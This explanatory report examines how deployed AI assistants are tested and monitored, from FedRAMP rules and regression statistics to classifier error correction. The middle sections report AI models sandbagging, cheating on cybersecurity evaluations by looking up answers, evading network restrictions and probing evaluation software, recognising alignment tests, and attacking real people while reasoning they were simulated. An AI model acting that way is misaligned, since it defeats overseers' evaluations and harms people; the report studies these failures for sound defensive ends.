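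Neither testing on a schedule nor testing after changes is enough alone, and they suit different tests. Cheap automated checks can run every night, and the full set of old tests can run on every change. Expert red-teamers are expensive, so they can work before major releases and every few months. The retailer's rewritten refund requirement already combines both methods.

### Continuous monitoring in US federal computer security

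US federal agencies have worked with this combination for years. The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 and instructions from the White House budget office require them to monitor the security of their information systems continuously. In the main guide to setting up such a programme, NIST's SP 800-137, "continuous" means often enough to support decisions about risk, rather than without interruption. That is one answer to the workshop participant's question.

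The most detailed current rules come from FedRAMP, which certifies cloud services for federal agencies and rewrote its rules in 2026. According to FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*, the programme has mostly replaced the term "continuous monitoring" with "Ongoing Certification", because most people involved had come to take the old term to mean vulnerability scans. The new duties are broader, and a provider that fails to perform them loses its certification. AI testing could easily be reduced in the same way, to a nightly run of stock prompts.

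FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) sets intervals for finding weaknesses according to the service's certification class. Classes run from A to D, and the checks become more frequent towards D:

| What the provider checks | Class B | Class C | Class D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples of similar machines and software | 7 days | 3 days | 1 day |
| Everything likely to drift | 1 month | 14 days | 7 days |
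| Everything else | 6 months | 1 month | 1 month |

These intervals are recommendations, but the rules on confirming that components work as documented are firmer. Under FedRAMP's newer certification track, providers must confirm this for automated components at least every seven days in Class B and every three days in Class C. All providers must confirm it for everything that isn't automated at least every three months. FedRAMP (2026) made the rules on detecting weaknesses mandatory from 7 December 2026, with a grace period until March 2027, to match a directive from the US cybersecurity agency CISA.

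Two of these rules would work well for AI. Providers must treat a failure of their detection process as a vulnerability, so a test that silently stops running counts as a fault. FedRAMP also counts out-of-date documentation as a vulnerability. By the same logic, a retailer whose release record lists an old system prompt would have something to fix even if no one had attacked its assistant.

Changes trigger checks and notices in addition to the scheduled ones. Providers should automatically check samples of anything new or significantly changed. FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) sorts significant changes by how much they alter. Routine changes, such as ordinary patches, need no notice. The provider must tell its customers about an "adaptive" change within ten business days after finishing it. For a "transformative" change, it must announce its initial plans at least 30 business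 days before starting and its final plans at least ten business days before starting, then report again afterwards.

The examples for AI show where the scheme fits badly. Adding a model to an already approved AI service is an adaptive change if it doesn't expose federal customer data to new services. A new AI capability that affects this data in a different way is transformative. Classifying changes by their effect on data makes sense for confidentiality. But a new model can be much easier to manipulate than the old one while handling the same data, and the agency might hear of it two weeks after the change. Like the retailer, an agency that wants to test a new model before the change needs a contract that gives it earlier notice.

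Providers must also report to their agency customers every three months, and FedRAMP's *Collaborative Continuous Monitoring* (2026) requires the agencies to review each report. Most AI standards put no such duty on the buyer. A retailer gets no benefit from its supplier's release notes if it never reads them.

Federal monitoring has one large advantage over AI testing because many of its checks have a stable answer, such as whether a server has the latest patch. The NIST draft *Testable Controls and Security Capabilities for Continuous Monitoring* (Takamura and Licata, 2025) gives a method for finding the controls in the agency's catalogue that automatable tests can assess. An AI assistant, however, can pass a test one day and fail it the next without having changed, so testers need a rule for telling a real decline from chance.

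### Regression tests, automated attacks and unannounced changes

A regression test reruns a fixed set of tests after a change to see whether anything that worked has stopped working. The retailer's set would include attacks that succeeded until it fixed the weakness, attacks that never succeeded, and honest requests, to catch any rise in wrongful refusals. The tester runs the old and new versions on the same prompts with the same judge and compares them prompt by prompt.

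In ordinary software, one new failure normally means the change broke something. A language model's answers can vary between runs, so the tester has to repeat each prompt. Suppose the old version resisted an attack in 20 runs out of 20 and the new one fails in three out of 20. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of three or more failures would be about 0.1%, so this looks like a real decline. But in a set of 1,000 such prompts, about one would reach three failures by chance. The remedy is to rerun the flagged prompts, perhaps 100 times each, before delaying a release.

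The changes a regression set can detect depend on its prompts. In tests of the Jev filter, the unfiltered model answered 67% of 520 harmful requests from one collection and 89% of 200 from another. With the filter, the answer rate for the first collection stayed near zero across a wide range of thresholds, because the filter gave nearly all of those prompts very high harmfulness scores. The answer rate for the second collection was more sensitive to the threshold. A regression set of blatant requests could therefore produce the same results even if the filter became much more lenient. Borderline prompts are more useful for detecting a change, though their results also vary more from run to run.

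Regression tests check only for known failures, so a firm also needs automated adversarial testing, in which a program searches for new attacks and adapts them to the system's defenses. When an attack succeeds, engineers repair the weakness, test the repair against variations the program generates to check that it covers more than one wording, and add the attack to the regression set so that they notice if a later update undoes the repair. Vassilev recommends much the same cycle because prompts that beat the old policy may fail against the new one. The attacking program also needs updating, because a model trained against it learns its patterns.

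The retailer also doesn't control the model. Workshop participants told Rao and colleagues that they struggled to keep up with suppliers' rapid releases. The easy precautions are to buy access to a fixed version where the supplier offers one, and to log the version name returned with each reply. The supplier can still change the serving software, or a filter in front of the model, without changing the version name.

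To catch this, the retailer can send the same harmless questions every day and compare the answers with earlier ones. The text may vary even at temperature 0, so the retailer has to compare how often each kind of answer appears. Suppose the model opened its answer to a question with "Certainly" in 300 of 500 runs last week and in 225 of 500 today. The drop from 60% to 45% is nearly five times the standard error of the difference, so it would very rarely happen by chance. Questions that the model answers inconsistently work best, because small changes in the probabilities show up in the count.

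This check can detect a change but can't show whether it matters for safety, so an alarm should start the regression test. The check can also miss a change to a filter that harmless questions don't trigger. Adding some borderline prompts would help, but the supplier's abuse monitoring may flag an account that sends them daily, so the retailer should get the supplier's approval first.

### The arithmetic of a nightly test

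Suppose the retailer runs 1,000 test prompts every night and the assistant normally fails 1% of them. That averages ten failures a night, but the number varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 3.1. The retailer sets an alarm for any night with 20 or more failures.

If nothing has changed, the chance of at least 20 failures in a night is about 0.33%, so a false alarm occurs about once in 300 nights. If an update doubles the failure rate to 2%, the expected number of failures is 20, and the alarm has a 53% chance of sounding each night. The retailer then has a 78% chance of learning about the problem within two nights.

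A small rise is much harder to detect. If the failure rate goes from 1% to 1.2%, a fifth more attacks succeed, but the chance of 20 or more failures is only about 2.1% a night. The alarm would take 49 nights on average to go off, and there is a one in eight chance that it would not go off within 100 nights.

Lowering the alarm to 16 failures would cut the average delay in detecting this small rise to about a week, but it would cause a false alarm about every three weeks. Staff who have investigated several false alarms tend to stop investigating. The retailer could instead run ten times as many prompts, at ten times the cost. With 10,000 prompts a night and an alarm at 128 failures, the rise to 1.2% would take about four nights to detect, and false alarms would be about as rare as at the original alarm level.

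A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, gets more information from the same 1,000 prompts. The simple alarm uses only the current night's results. *CUSUM and EWMA Control Charts*, a guide from the statistics software maker JMP, explains that a CUSUM chart also uses past data. Twelve or 13 failures on one night mean little, but two weeks of such nights are hard to explain by chance.

Each night, the retailer subtracts a reference value from the number of failures and adds the result to the chart's running total, never letting the total fall below zero. *Statistical Process Control*, a set of university lecture slides (Bourazas, 2026), puts the reference value halfway between the normal level and the level the chart should catch. Among charts with equally rare false alarms, this choice detects a shift to that level soonest. The normal level here is 10 failures a night and the level to catch is 12,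 so the reference value is 11.

Suppose five nights bring 13, 8, 14, 12 and 15 failures. The total goes to 2, then to 0, then to 3, 4 and 8. The simple alarm would have stayed silent throughout, and so far the chart has too. If the retailer sounds the alarm when the total reaches 19, false alarms again come roughly once in 300 nights. The table compares the average number of nights to an alarm, with approximate figures for the chart:

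| True failure rate | 20 failures in one night | Running total of 19 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (no change) | 304 | about 300 |
| 1.2% | 49 | about 17 |
| 2% | 1.9 | about 2.7 |

The CUSUM chart finds the small rise in about a third of the time but is slightly slower with the large one. JMP gives a similar comparison for standard charts that watch for changes in both directions. To detect a shift of half a standard deviation, the ordinary chart needs 155 samples on average and the CUSUM needs 38. For three-quarters of a standard deviation, they need 82 and 17, and the ordinary chart is faster only beyond about 2.5 standard deviations. The rise from 1% to 1.2% is a shift of about 0.64 standard deviations. Since both alarms use the same nightly data, the retailer can run both, though this produces somewhat more false alarms.

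All these figures assume that each prompt fails independently with the same probability, which isn't true of real prompts. If ten prompts failed every night and the other 990 never did, there would be no random variation, and an 11th failure would be worth investigating at once. Shared causes, such as a change in the AI judge or a busy night on the supplier's servers, can instead change many results together and set off an alarm that should almost never occur according to these figures. The retailer should therefore run the suite for several weeks on an unchanged system and set its alarms from the variation it sees.

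### Why a fixed suite can't find a new attack

A chart can't show a problem that its data don't cover. Suppose someone publishes a trick on Monday that gets an improper refund in one chat out of three. If none of the 1,000 prompts resembles the trick, Monday night's run produces about ten failures, as usual, and the running total stays where it was. The results are accurate for those prompts but don't measure the new danger.

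Results on a fixed test suite can improve when protection has not. If the same ten prompts fail every night and engineers fix them, the recorded failure rate falls to zero, but the results don't show whether the fixes work on other prompts. Some defences that did well on fixed tests have failed far more often against adaptive attackers.

The retailer can slow this decay by replacing part of the suite every month with attacks from its red team, public competitions and incident reports. Fresh attacks usually succeed more often than old ones, so adding them to the same chart will raise the failure rate and cause a false alarm. Charting the stable part alone, and reporting the new part separately until it has its own baseline, avoids this problem.

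Even an updated test suite contains only attacks that someone has found and shared. A fraudster who invents a trick has no reason to tell the retailer about it, so the first evidence may be an unexplained rise in refunds in the live system's payment records.

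## Why behaviour in tests and in real use can differ

Even a test that includes the right attacks can give a wrong picture of the furniture retailer's assistant, because the assistant may behave differently with customers than with testers. Bengio and colleagues describe this evaluation gap and attribute it to three limitations: many tests are poor measures of what they are meant to assess, good scores don't predict behaviour in real use, and nobody can foresee every failure before release.

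### Three limitations of testing before release

Multiple-choice tests are a common example of bad measurement. Software can mark them easily, but a model can often find the right option by a shortcut, such as ruling out the implausible ones, so its score overstates its ability. Scores can also be too low. Bengio and colleagues cite experiments in which models underperformed during evaluations, a pattern called sandbagging. In a test of dangerous abilities, a score that is too low is the more serious error, because the developer may release the model with too few safeguards.

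Benchmark scores can also miss a change that users would notice. In one experiment described by Bengio and colleagues, researchers trained models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores were similar to those of more reliable versions. A retailer that makes its assistant friendlier could have the same problem, although doing so with a line in the system prompt may have less effect than training.

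Bengio and colleagues also cite a medical study in which, they write, models with strong benchmark scores gave unsafe or ambiguous answers "across more than 300,000 real interactions". The original paper, *Real-World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)*, instead describes an evaluation of an assistant made by the company Hippocratic AI, which talks to patients by phone about follow-up care, health education and administrative matters. The company had 6,234 American nurses and doctors evaluate more than 307,000 calls with the assistant and flag errors. Its own nurses then reviewed the flagged calls, and physicians settled the difficult ones. The share of correct medical advice rose from about 80% in the earliest version to 96.79%, 98.75% and 99.38% in the next three.

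The callers in Hippocratic AI's study were clinicians rather than patients. *Polaris 3.0 Safety Constellation Architecture* describes 307,038 "test calls" and counts them separately from 1.85 million calls with patients. A later paper from the company, *Perfecting Human–AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues, 2026), places the study before real-world deployment. The study was therefore a very large pre-release test that the company ran on its own product. It suggests that long conversations with experts reveal errors that exam questions miss, but it can't show how behaviour changes after release. The figures also need some caution, since the 2026 paper gives 93.23% for the version that scored 96.79% in the original.

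Tests miss some failures because nobody thought to look for them. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers got past models' safety training just by putting harmful requests in the past tense. In a more serious case, Anthropic has acknowledged that its pre-release auditing did not warn it of the severe misalignment its models later showed in cybersecurity incidents. The company has since added a hacking exercise that cannot be solved within the permitted limits, to see whether a model goes outside them.

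### Test questions that leak

Developers train models on text that comes largely from the web, where test questions and answers also circulate. A model that has seen a question in training may recall the answer instead of working it out. For example, if 300 of a test's 1,000 questions appeared in the training data, and the model answers all of those correctly but only 60% of the rest, it scores 72%. Users who ask it new questions get a correct answer 60% of the time.

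Outsiders can seldom measure this effect, because developers disclose little about the overlap between training and test data. The evidence is better for answers leaking during the test, which distorts the score in the same way. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on cybersecurity evaluations of five leading models, with 475 runs for each. All five cheated, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). Models looked up answers online, worked around network restrictions, and probed the evaluation software for clues. When AISI asked them about it, they both named what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time. More capable models did not cheat more often, and AISI thinks the behaviour depends more on how developers train a model than on its ability.

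Whether the error overstates or understates risk depends on what the test measures. Cheating on a test of hacking skill makes a model look more skilled than it is, so the developer may add unnecessary safeguards. When the test measures a safeguard, leaked questions make the product look safer than it is, and users bear the consequences.

### A new format or new software

Safety benchmarks usually test a model without its scaffold, the surrounding software that may split a task into parts or pass work between several copies of the model. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), first released in March and revised in October, measured how much a scaffold changes the results. It tested six leading models on four sets of questions, covering social bias, truthfulness, refusal of harmless requests, and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whatever they say.

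Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds. In the ReAct scaffold, the model alternates between reasoning and acting. In the multi-agent scaffold, several copies of the model work on the same question. In the map-reduce scaffold, separate calls to the model each handle part of the question, and a final call combines their answers. Gringras registered the plan in advance and collected 60,112 scored answers. In a smaller experiment, five models gave 4,400 answers to the same questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form.

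| Change | Effect on the score, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Direct question to ReAct | −0.8 |
| Direct question to multi-agent | −0.8 |
| Direct question to map-reduce | −7.3 |
| Multiple choice to open-ended, social bias | +4.8 |
| Multiple choice to open-ended, sycophancy | +19.6 |
| Multiple choice to open-ended, general knowledge | −9.2 |

Two of the scaffolds made almost no difference on average. Map-reduce produced about one more unsafe answer in every 14, and Gringras traced much of the problem to how the scaffold divided multiple-choice questions. It usually dropped the answer options, so the workers treated the question as open-ended, and the final call then had to turn their answers into one of the options. A similar error could happen in the retailer's assistant if the software splits a long complaint into parts and the call that decides on the refund never receives the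 sentence about the expired return period.

The effect of a scaffold also varies widely with the model inside it, which the averages do not show. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

The format results only partly support the criticism of multiple-choice tests. Multiple-choice questions inflated scores on general knowledge, as the argument about shortcuts predicts, but they made models look worse on bias and sycophancy. The size of these effects depends partly on scoring, because software extracted the chosen option from multiple-choice answers while an AI judge marked the open-ended ones. Gringras therefore attributes the gaps to measurement and does not claim that either format makes a model safer. Claude Opus 4.6 built most of the test software and was also one of the models tested, so Gringras asks for an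 independent team to repeat the study.

### What people add

Most benchmarks leave out the user. In one randomised trial, 1,298 people in the UK each received a medical scenario written by doctors and had to work out what might be wrong and what to do, such as see a GP or go to hospital. Three of the four groups used a language model. According to Bangor University (2026), they made no better decisions than the fourth group, which relied on methods such as online searches or their own judgment. Participants often didn't know what information the model needed, and its replies mixed good recommendations with poor ones.

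The model and the user both contributed to the failure. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji explains that users entered incomplete information or misread the first reply, while models fixed on a single term or answered similar symptoms inconsistently. A test that gives the model a complete description of the case removes the problem of incomplete information. Written cases are still useful. Ranji also describes a study in which ChatGPT Health received written descriptions of patients and, in more than half of the emergencies, advised seeking care within 24 to 48 hours instead of immediately.

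For dangerous uses, *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing people alone, the AI system alone, and people using the system. It divides the performance of people with AI by that of people without it, so a ratio of 1 means the system adds nothing and 5 means it makes people five times as effective. The comparison can reveal danger that a test of the model alone would miss, because a skilled person may correct the model's mistakes and carry out a plan that the model couldn't finish. It can also show that an alarming answer gives people little they couldn't have found with a search engine.

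Such trials can take months, during which developers release new models. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore suggest predicting a new version's ratio from its benchmark scores and running trials with people as spot checks. This saves time only if the relationship between scores and human performance stays the same from one model to the next. The medical trial is a reason to doubt that it will, so the spot checks would have to be frequent.

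### When a model suspects a test

Test scenarios often look artificial. They may contain invented companies, very tidy files, or a temptation that appears at a convenient moment. Recent models notice such signs. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

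That figure weakens any evidence of good behaviour from those tests. If the model behaves better when it suspects a test, the results are too favourable. The 4% of cases in which it took the situation to be real without reservation are too few, and perhaps too unusual, to show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test.

But the figure does not show that the model behaved well because it suspected a test, or that it would behave badly elsewhere. An employee who suspects that a strange email comes from the company's auditors may still refuse its request for the right reasons. The figure also does not show that the model can tell tests from real work, since that depends on how often it suspects a test with real users. If it did so in 90% of real tasks too, the suspicion would hardly separate the two settings. If it did so in 1% of them, its behaviour in tests could be a poor guide to its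 behaviour in use.

Models can also be wrong about whether they are in a test. During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

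Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This is sound advice because a model that wrongly believes it is in a simulation can do the same harm in live use. When a model suspects it is being tested, evaluators therefore have more reason to discount good results than bad ones.

Some evidence suggests that test results can also be too pessimistic. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026), a Russian-language news report on an OpenAI article, describes a study of metagaming, which is roughly a model's reasoning about the test or its scoring instead of the task. According to the report, models that did more metagaming followed warnings more often in real work than in similar tests. A developer therefore can't correct for the effect by marking down every result by a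 fixed amount.

### Hidden data, real conversations and varied formats

Keeping test data secret is the most direct remedy for leaks. In July 2026 NIST launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE) programme, which it describes as a "sequestered testbed" (NIST, 2026). Organisations with unpublished data submit a dataset and a task, and developers submit models. NIST runs the tests and publishes each model's scores with measures of uncertainty. Developers never receive the data, so they can't train on it. Every model is given the same questions and scored the same way.

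AITE does not yet test safety. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three initial tasks, which require a model to interpret images of quantum dot measurements (quantum dots are tiny structures that can trap single electrons), human genetic variants, and public emergencies that first responders might face. The programme began with results from a single model, participation is voluntary, and NIST plans to expand it in four phases as capacity allows. A similar programme could use attacks or borderline requests instead of images, but someone would have to supply them, and developers would have to volunteer for a test that might embarrass them.

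An ordinary operator also has a harder time keeping test questions secret. When the retailer tests its assistant, every prompt goes to the AI company's servers, so the retailer needs a contract that forbids the company from training on those prompts. Even secret questions can look like test questions, so a model can still recognise a test.

Tests built from real conversations include the omissions and misunderstandings that written cases leave out. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025) shows how to find such conversations. The researchers filtered large public collections of chatbot conversations and obtained about 11,000 on health, with 25,000 user messages. They classified the conversations by medical specialty and examined how people leave out context, express emotion, or ask leading questions that invite the chatbot to agree. Other public datasets on consumer health mostly contain single questions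 or synthetic exchanges, so they can't show a user adding a vital symptom in the fourth message.

The retailer could draw a random sample of its own past chats, remove names and addresses, and use them as test cases. Replaying them is difficult because the customer's second message answered the old assistant's first reply. If the new assistant asks a different question, that message no longer makes sense. The retailer can stop the replay at each customer message and judge only the new assistant's next reply, or have another AI model play the customer. The first method misses problems that build up over a conversation, and the second again relies on an artificial user.

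A test set sampled from past chats covers only past customers. It contains few examples of rare events, and none from people who gave up on the assistant before typing anything. A shop that has just opened in Poland has no Polish chats to sample. Testing for fraud requires a separate set of attacks, because a random sample of a few hundred chats might include only two or three fraud attempts.

Varying the format shows whether a result depends on how the tester asked the question. The retailer might present the same refund case as a short question, a long complaint with irrelevant details, and an exchange over six messages. If the assistant follows the policy in the first form and breaks it in the third, an average would hide the weakness, so the retailer should report the worst result next to the average. Each extra format means more tests to run, though, and a general-purpose model has far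 more possible uses than any tester can try. The retailer has an easier task because it can focus most of its testing on the one software set-up it uses.

### Checking the test against live results

The retailer can measure its evaluation gap by predicting a failure rate before release and comparing it with the rate in use. Suppose its tests suggest that the assistant will misstate the returns policy in 2% of chats. The retailer records this prediction, its definition of a misstatement and the mix of questions it expects. After release, staff use the same definition to label a random sample of 1,000 live chats. They find 50 misstatements, where the prediction implied about 20. Chance would rarely produce more than 30, so the test or its assumptions were wrong.

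A change in the mix of questions may explain part of the difference. Suppose that 80% of the test questions were about deliveries, with a failure rate of 1%, and 20% were about returns, with a failure rate of 6%. The overall failure rate would be the predicted 2%. If half of the live chats are about returns, the same failure rates give 3.5% overall. The change in mix then accounts for half of the three-point gap, and the retailer can correct for this by changing the proportions in its test.

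To explain the rest, the retailer can replay the failed chats in the test environment, several times each because answers vary. If the assistant fails there too, the test lacked such cases, and the retailer can add them. If it answers correctly, the live software may differ from the tested version, the customers' later messages may have caused the errors, or the model may behave better when it detects signs of a test. Running the same chats through the live set-up would help show whether a software difference is the cause.

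A close match between the error rates in testing and in live use is encouraging but can be a coincidence. A test whose delivery questions are too hard and whose return questions are too easy may still predict the right total, so the retailer should also compare the rates for each type of question. The comparison works much better for ordinary mistakes than for attacks, because a test can estimate how often attempted fraud succeeds, but the retailer doesn't know how many customers attempt it in live use. For a catastrophic failure, the retailer shouldn't wait to observe a rate in live use, because the test is meant to catch the failure before it happens.

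Mukherjee and colleagues report that version 4.0 of Hippocratic AI's assistant made no error in 99.9% of its connected calls. Their table compares this with 99.38% for version 3.0, the same figure that clinicians' test calls had produced a year earlier. If the table mixes test calls with patient calls, the difference between the versions could come from a better assistant or from a different kind of caller. Publishing separate rates for test calls and patient calls for the same version would show how well the clinicians' calls predict its performance with patients.

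## How systems are evaluated after release

To compare its predicted error rate with the real one, the furniture retailer needs a steady flow of evidence from the live assistant. Rao and colleagues define monitoring broadly, as any measurement of a system that is at least partly in working use, and divide it into six kinds:

| Kind | What the operator wants to know | Example for the retailer |
|---|---|---|
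| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Share of sampled chats that state the returns policy correctly |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Outages, slow replies, failed calls to the order database |
| Human factors | Do people understand the system and get good results from it? | Share of customers who repeat a question or ask for a person |
| Security | Can attackers manipulate or misuse it? | Refunds that follow unusually long chats |
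| Compliance | Does it follow the law and the firm's own rules? | Whether each chat tells customers that they are talking to an AI |
| Large-scale impacts | How does it affect people more widely? | Whether customers who write poor English get fewer of the refunds they are owed |

A system can pass one kind of monitoring and fail another. During the 44 days of the Instagram break-ins, Meta's support assistant was answering users and, according to the company, the recovery tool worked as intended, so operational and functionality checks could have looked normal throughout. Counting password resets that followed a change of email address might have exposed the intruders.

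Rao and colleagues found that security took up a larger share of the papers they reviewed, while practitioners in their workshops talked more about human factors. The team suggests that research on human factors may be lagging behind the need.

### What gets in the way

One workshop participant complained of "a lack of standards to monitor post-deployment monitoring against". Without such standards, a retailer that reads 20 of its AI assistant's chats a month and one that checks every chat automatically could both truthfully tell customers that they monitor their assistants. An assessor would have no agreed basis for failing either.

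*Statement 38* of the Australian government's AI standard requires agencies to test systems periodically after deployment, track performance and drift against metrics they define beforehand, and monitor inputs and outputs for abuse. The guidance also suggests checking whether some groups of people are not using the system. Although the statement is fairly detailed, it doesn't specify an interval between tests or a level of error at which an agency has to act. As with tests before release, a standard could let each firm set these numbers but require it to write them down in advance, so that an assessor could check the firm's practice against them.

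Each company in the supply chain also sees only part of the relevant information. The AI company can see prompts and replies from many shops but doesn't know which refunds were improper. The retailer knows about its own refunds but can't see that the same trick worked at another shop the day before. Rao and colleagues cite legal obstacles to pooling this information, since logs may contain personal data and contracts with business customers may forbid sharing. The developer of an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, may see none of this activity and can't withdraw the model.

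Privacy limits what a firm can do even with its own data. Customers type addresses, health complaints and sometimes card numbers into chats, and staff who read the chats see all of it. Removing names helps only partly, because the time and details of a conversation can identify someone.

The remaining obstacles to monitoring are growth in use, cost and weak incentives. A review team that could read a tenth of a retailer's chats at launch may manage only a hundredth after the business expands, and tracing long tasks by AI agents takes a lot of computing power. Workshop participants said that customers don't readily pay for monitoring and that firms have little incentive to report incidents. A retailer that looks harder for errors finds more of them, and may then have to repay customers who would never have complained.

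These findings list complaints from people who chose to attend, and they are based on notes rather than recordings. They are good evidence that practitioners face each obstacle, but they don't show how common or serious any of them is.

### Logs, classifiers and human reviewers

Logging comes first because most other methods depend on it. If the retailer keeps only the assistant's final replies, it can't tell later whether the model, a filter or the order database caused an improper refund. It needs the customer's messages, the documents the assistant retrieved, the actions the assistant took and the version in use. These records are often spread across several companies' servers, which makes them hard to combine.

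AI systems need fuller logs than ordinary software because investigators may not be able to reproduce a fault. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop raised this concern. They also warned that conventional monitoring of networks and user identities may miss prompt injection, since a manipulated assistant uses its normal permissions. A log alone can't show that a reply was wrong, and the assistant's own account of its actions may be false, so a retailer whose assistant issues refunds has to check them against its payment records.

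Automated classifiers can check every conversation and stop one in progress. They work best on harms for which the developer had plenty of examples. A classifier that detects abusive language will pass a polite, fluent but wrong statement of the returns policy. One that scores each chat separately will miss a fraudster who spreads an attack over five chats. Tricks that work on the assistant may also work on the classifier.

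Human reviewers can recognise harm that nobody trained a classifier to find, but they read too little to find rare events. Suppose that 100 of a million conversations are harmful and staff read a random 1,000. They have about a 9.5% chance of seeing even one harmful conversation, and would need to read about 29,500 to have a 95% chance. Random samples are therefore good for measuring common faults, such as a misstatement in 5% of chats, but nearly useless for something that happens once in 10,000. Reviewers can also judge only what appears in the text, so they won't know if a customer followed bad advice a week later.

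### Summaries, live attacks and rewards

Some developers try to learn from conversations without having people read them. Anthropic's tool Clio, for example, uses AI to summarize patterns of use across large numbers of chats. From such a summary, the retailer could learn that hundreds of customers are asking whether a cot is safe for a newborn, a type of question it never tested.

The added privacy reduces detail, a trade-off that Clio's developers acknowledge, according to Rao and colleagues. A tool that leaves out small groups so that nobody can identify a customer will also leave out a new fraud that only three people have tried. Clio's developers also concede that it can't determine for certain why someone made a request. A question about how refund checks work could come from a thief or from a customer waiting for a refund.

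Adversarial tests of the live system can reveal faults that don't appear in a test environment, such as a filter that someone switched off during the Christmas rush. Using ordinary customer accounts and wording also gives the model fewer signs that it is being tested. The retailer needs a way to reverse the test payments and must label the test chats so that they don't count as real fraud. The results show how well the safeguards hold against these testers, but not how many real customers are attacking.

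Bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting flaws, bring in people whose ideas differ from those of the firm's own testers. They can also give someone who might exploit a flaw a reason to report it instead. For example, if a trick would earn a fraudster €250 before the retailer noticed, a €300 reward is the better offer. Bounties work well for weaknesses that someone can demonstrate on demand, but poorly for a slow decline in the quality of answers or for harms whose victims don't know they have been harmed. If no reports arrive for a month, the system may be sound, the reward may be too small, or people who find flaws may not know where to report them. One workshop participant found it unclear where to report a model's behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary software vulnerability.

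### Estimating a rare harm from imperfect flags

A classifier that looks very accurate can still greatly overstate how common a rare harm is. Of the million conversations in the earlier example, 100 are harmful. A classifier that catches 90% of them produces 90 correct flags. If it also wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 999,900 conversations, it adds about 1,000 false flags, so only about 8% of its roughly 1,090 flags are correct. If the retailer counted every flag as a real case, its estimate would be about 11 times the true number.

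The retailer can correct for this if it knows the classifier's error rates. Let *p* be the true share of harmful conversations, *s* the share of harmful ones that the classifier catches, and *f* the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags. The share of all conversations that it flags, *q*, is then

*q* = *p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

Here *q* is 0.00109, *s* is 0.9 and *f* is 0.001, so *p* is 0.00009 / 0.899, or about 0.0001, which matches the true figure of 100 in a million. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

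The correction fails if the false-flag rate is even slightly off. Suppose the retailer believes the classifier flags 0.1% of harmless conversations, but the real rate is 0.11%. The classifier then raises about 1,190 flags, and the formula gives about 211 harmful conversations, more than twice the true number. If the real rate is 0.09%, the formula gives about −11, which is impossible. The estimate is so fragile because harmful conversations produce only 90 flags, while a 10% change in the roughly 1,000 false flags adds or removes about 100.

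To measure the false-flag rate to within about 0.01 percentage points with 95% confidence, the retailer would need to run the classifier on roughly 400,000 conversations that it already knew to be harmless. Even then, the rate could rise as customers change, and the extra false flags would look like a rise in harm. If both error rates were known exactly, chance would still typically put the estimate anywhere between about 30 and 170.

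Reading the flagged conversations gives a much better estimate than the formula. At two minutes each, staff can read all 1,090 in about 36 hours and find the 90 that are harmful. Dividing 90 by the catch rate of 0.9 gives an estimated total of 100 harmful conversations, and the false-flag rate no longer matters. If the readers judge correctly, chance moves this estimate by only about seven either way. If staff have time to read only 300 randomly chosen flags, the range widens to about 67 to 133, which is still better than the formula's.

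The remaining weak point is the catch rate, the share of harmful conversations that the classifier flags. Developers usually measure it on harmful examples they already have, which are probably easier to catch than ones they have never seen. If they assumed a rate of 90% but the true rate were 60%, staff would find 60 of 100 harmful conversations, divide by 0.9 and report 67. Checking the unflagged conversations is hardly practical. If the classifier does catch 90%, only ten harmful ones are left among nearly a million, and staff would have to read about a quarter of a million to have a 95% chance of finding one.

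Evidence from another source, such as customer complaints, provides a check that takes less work. If complaints independently identify 20 harmful conversations and the classifier had flagged 16 of them, this suggests a catch rate of 80% rather than 90%, which raises the estimated number of harmful conversations from 100 to about 113. With only 20 complaints the check is rough, but it will still detect a classifier that misses half of what customers notice. It also assumes that the harms people complain about are as easy to flag as the others.

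### What counts as an incident

Incident reports start from harm or a near miss, so they can reveal problems that no classifier was built to find. Slides from NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguish incident reporting, a formal notice to a designated government body, from the continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers and governments. No single definition of a reportable incident is in general use, and each public database of AI incidents applies its own criteria. Workshop participants told Rao and colleagues that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage.

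*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, guidance that three US agencies (CISA, NIST and the National Security Agency) released in October 2026, defines one kind of event. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. The practices are voluntary and mainly address organisations that train or test highly capable agents with little human supervision, though they may also apply to firms that deploy such agents.

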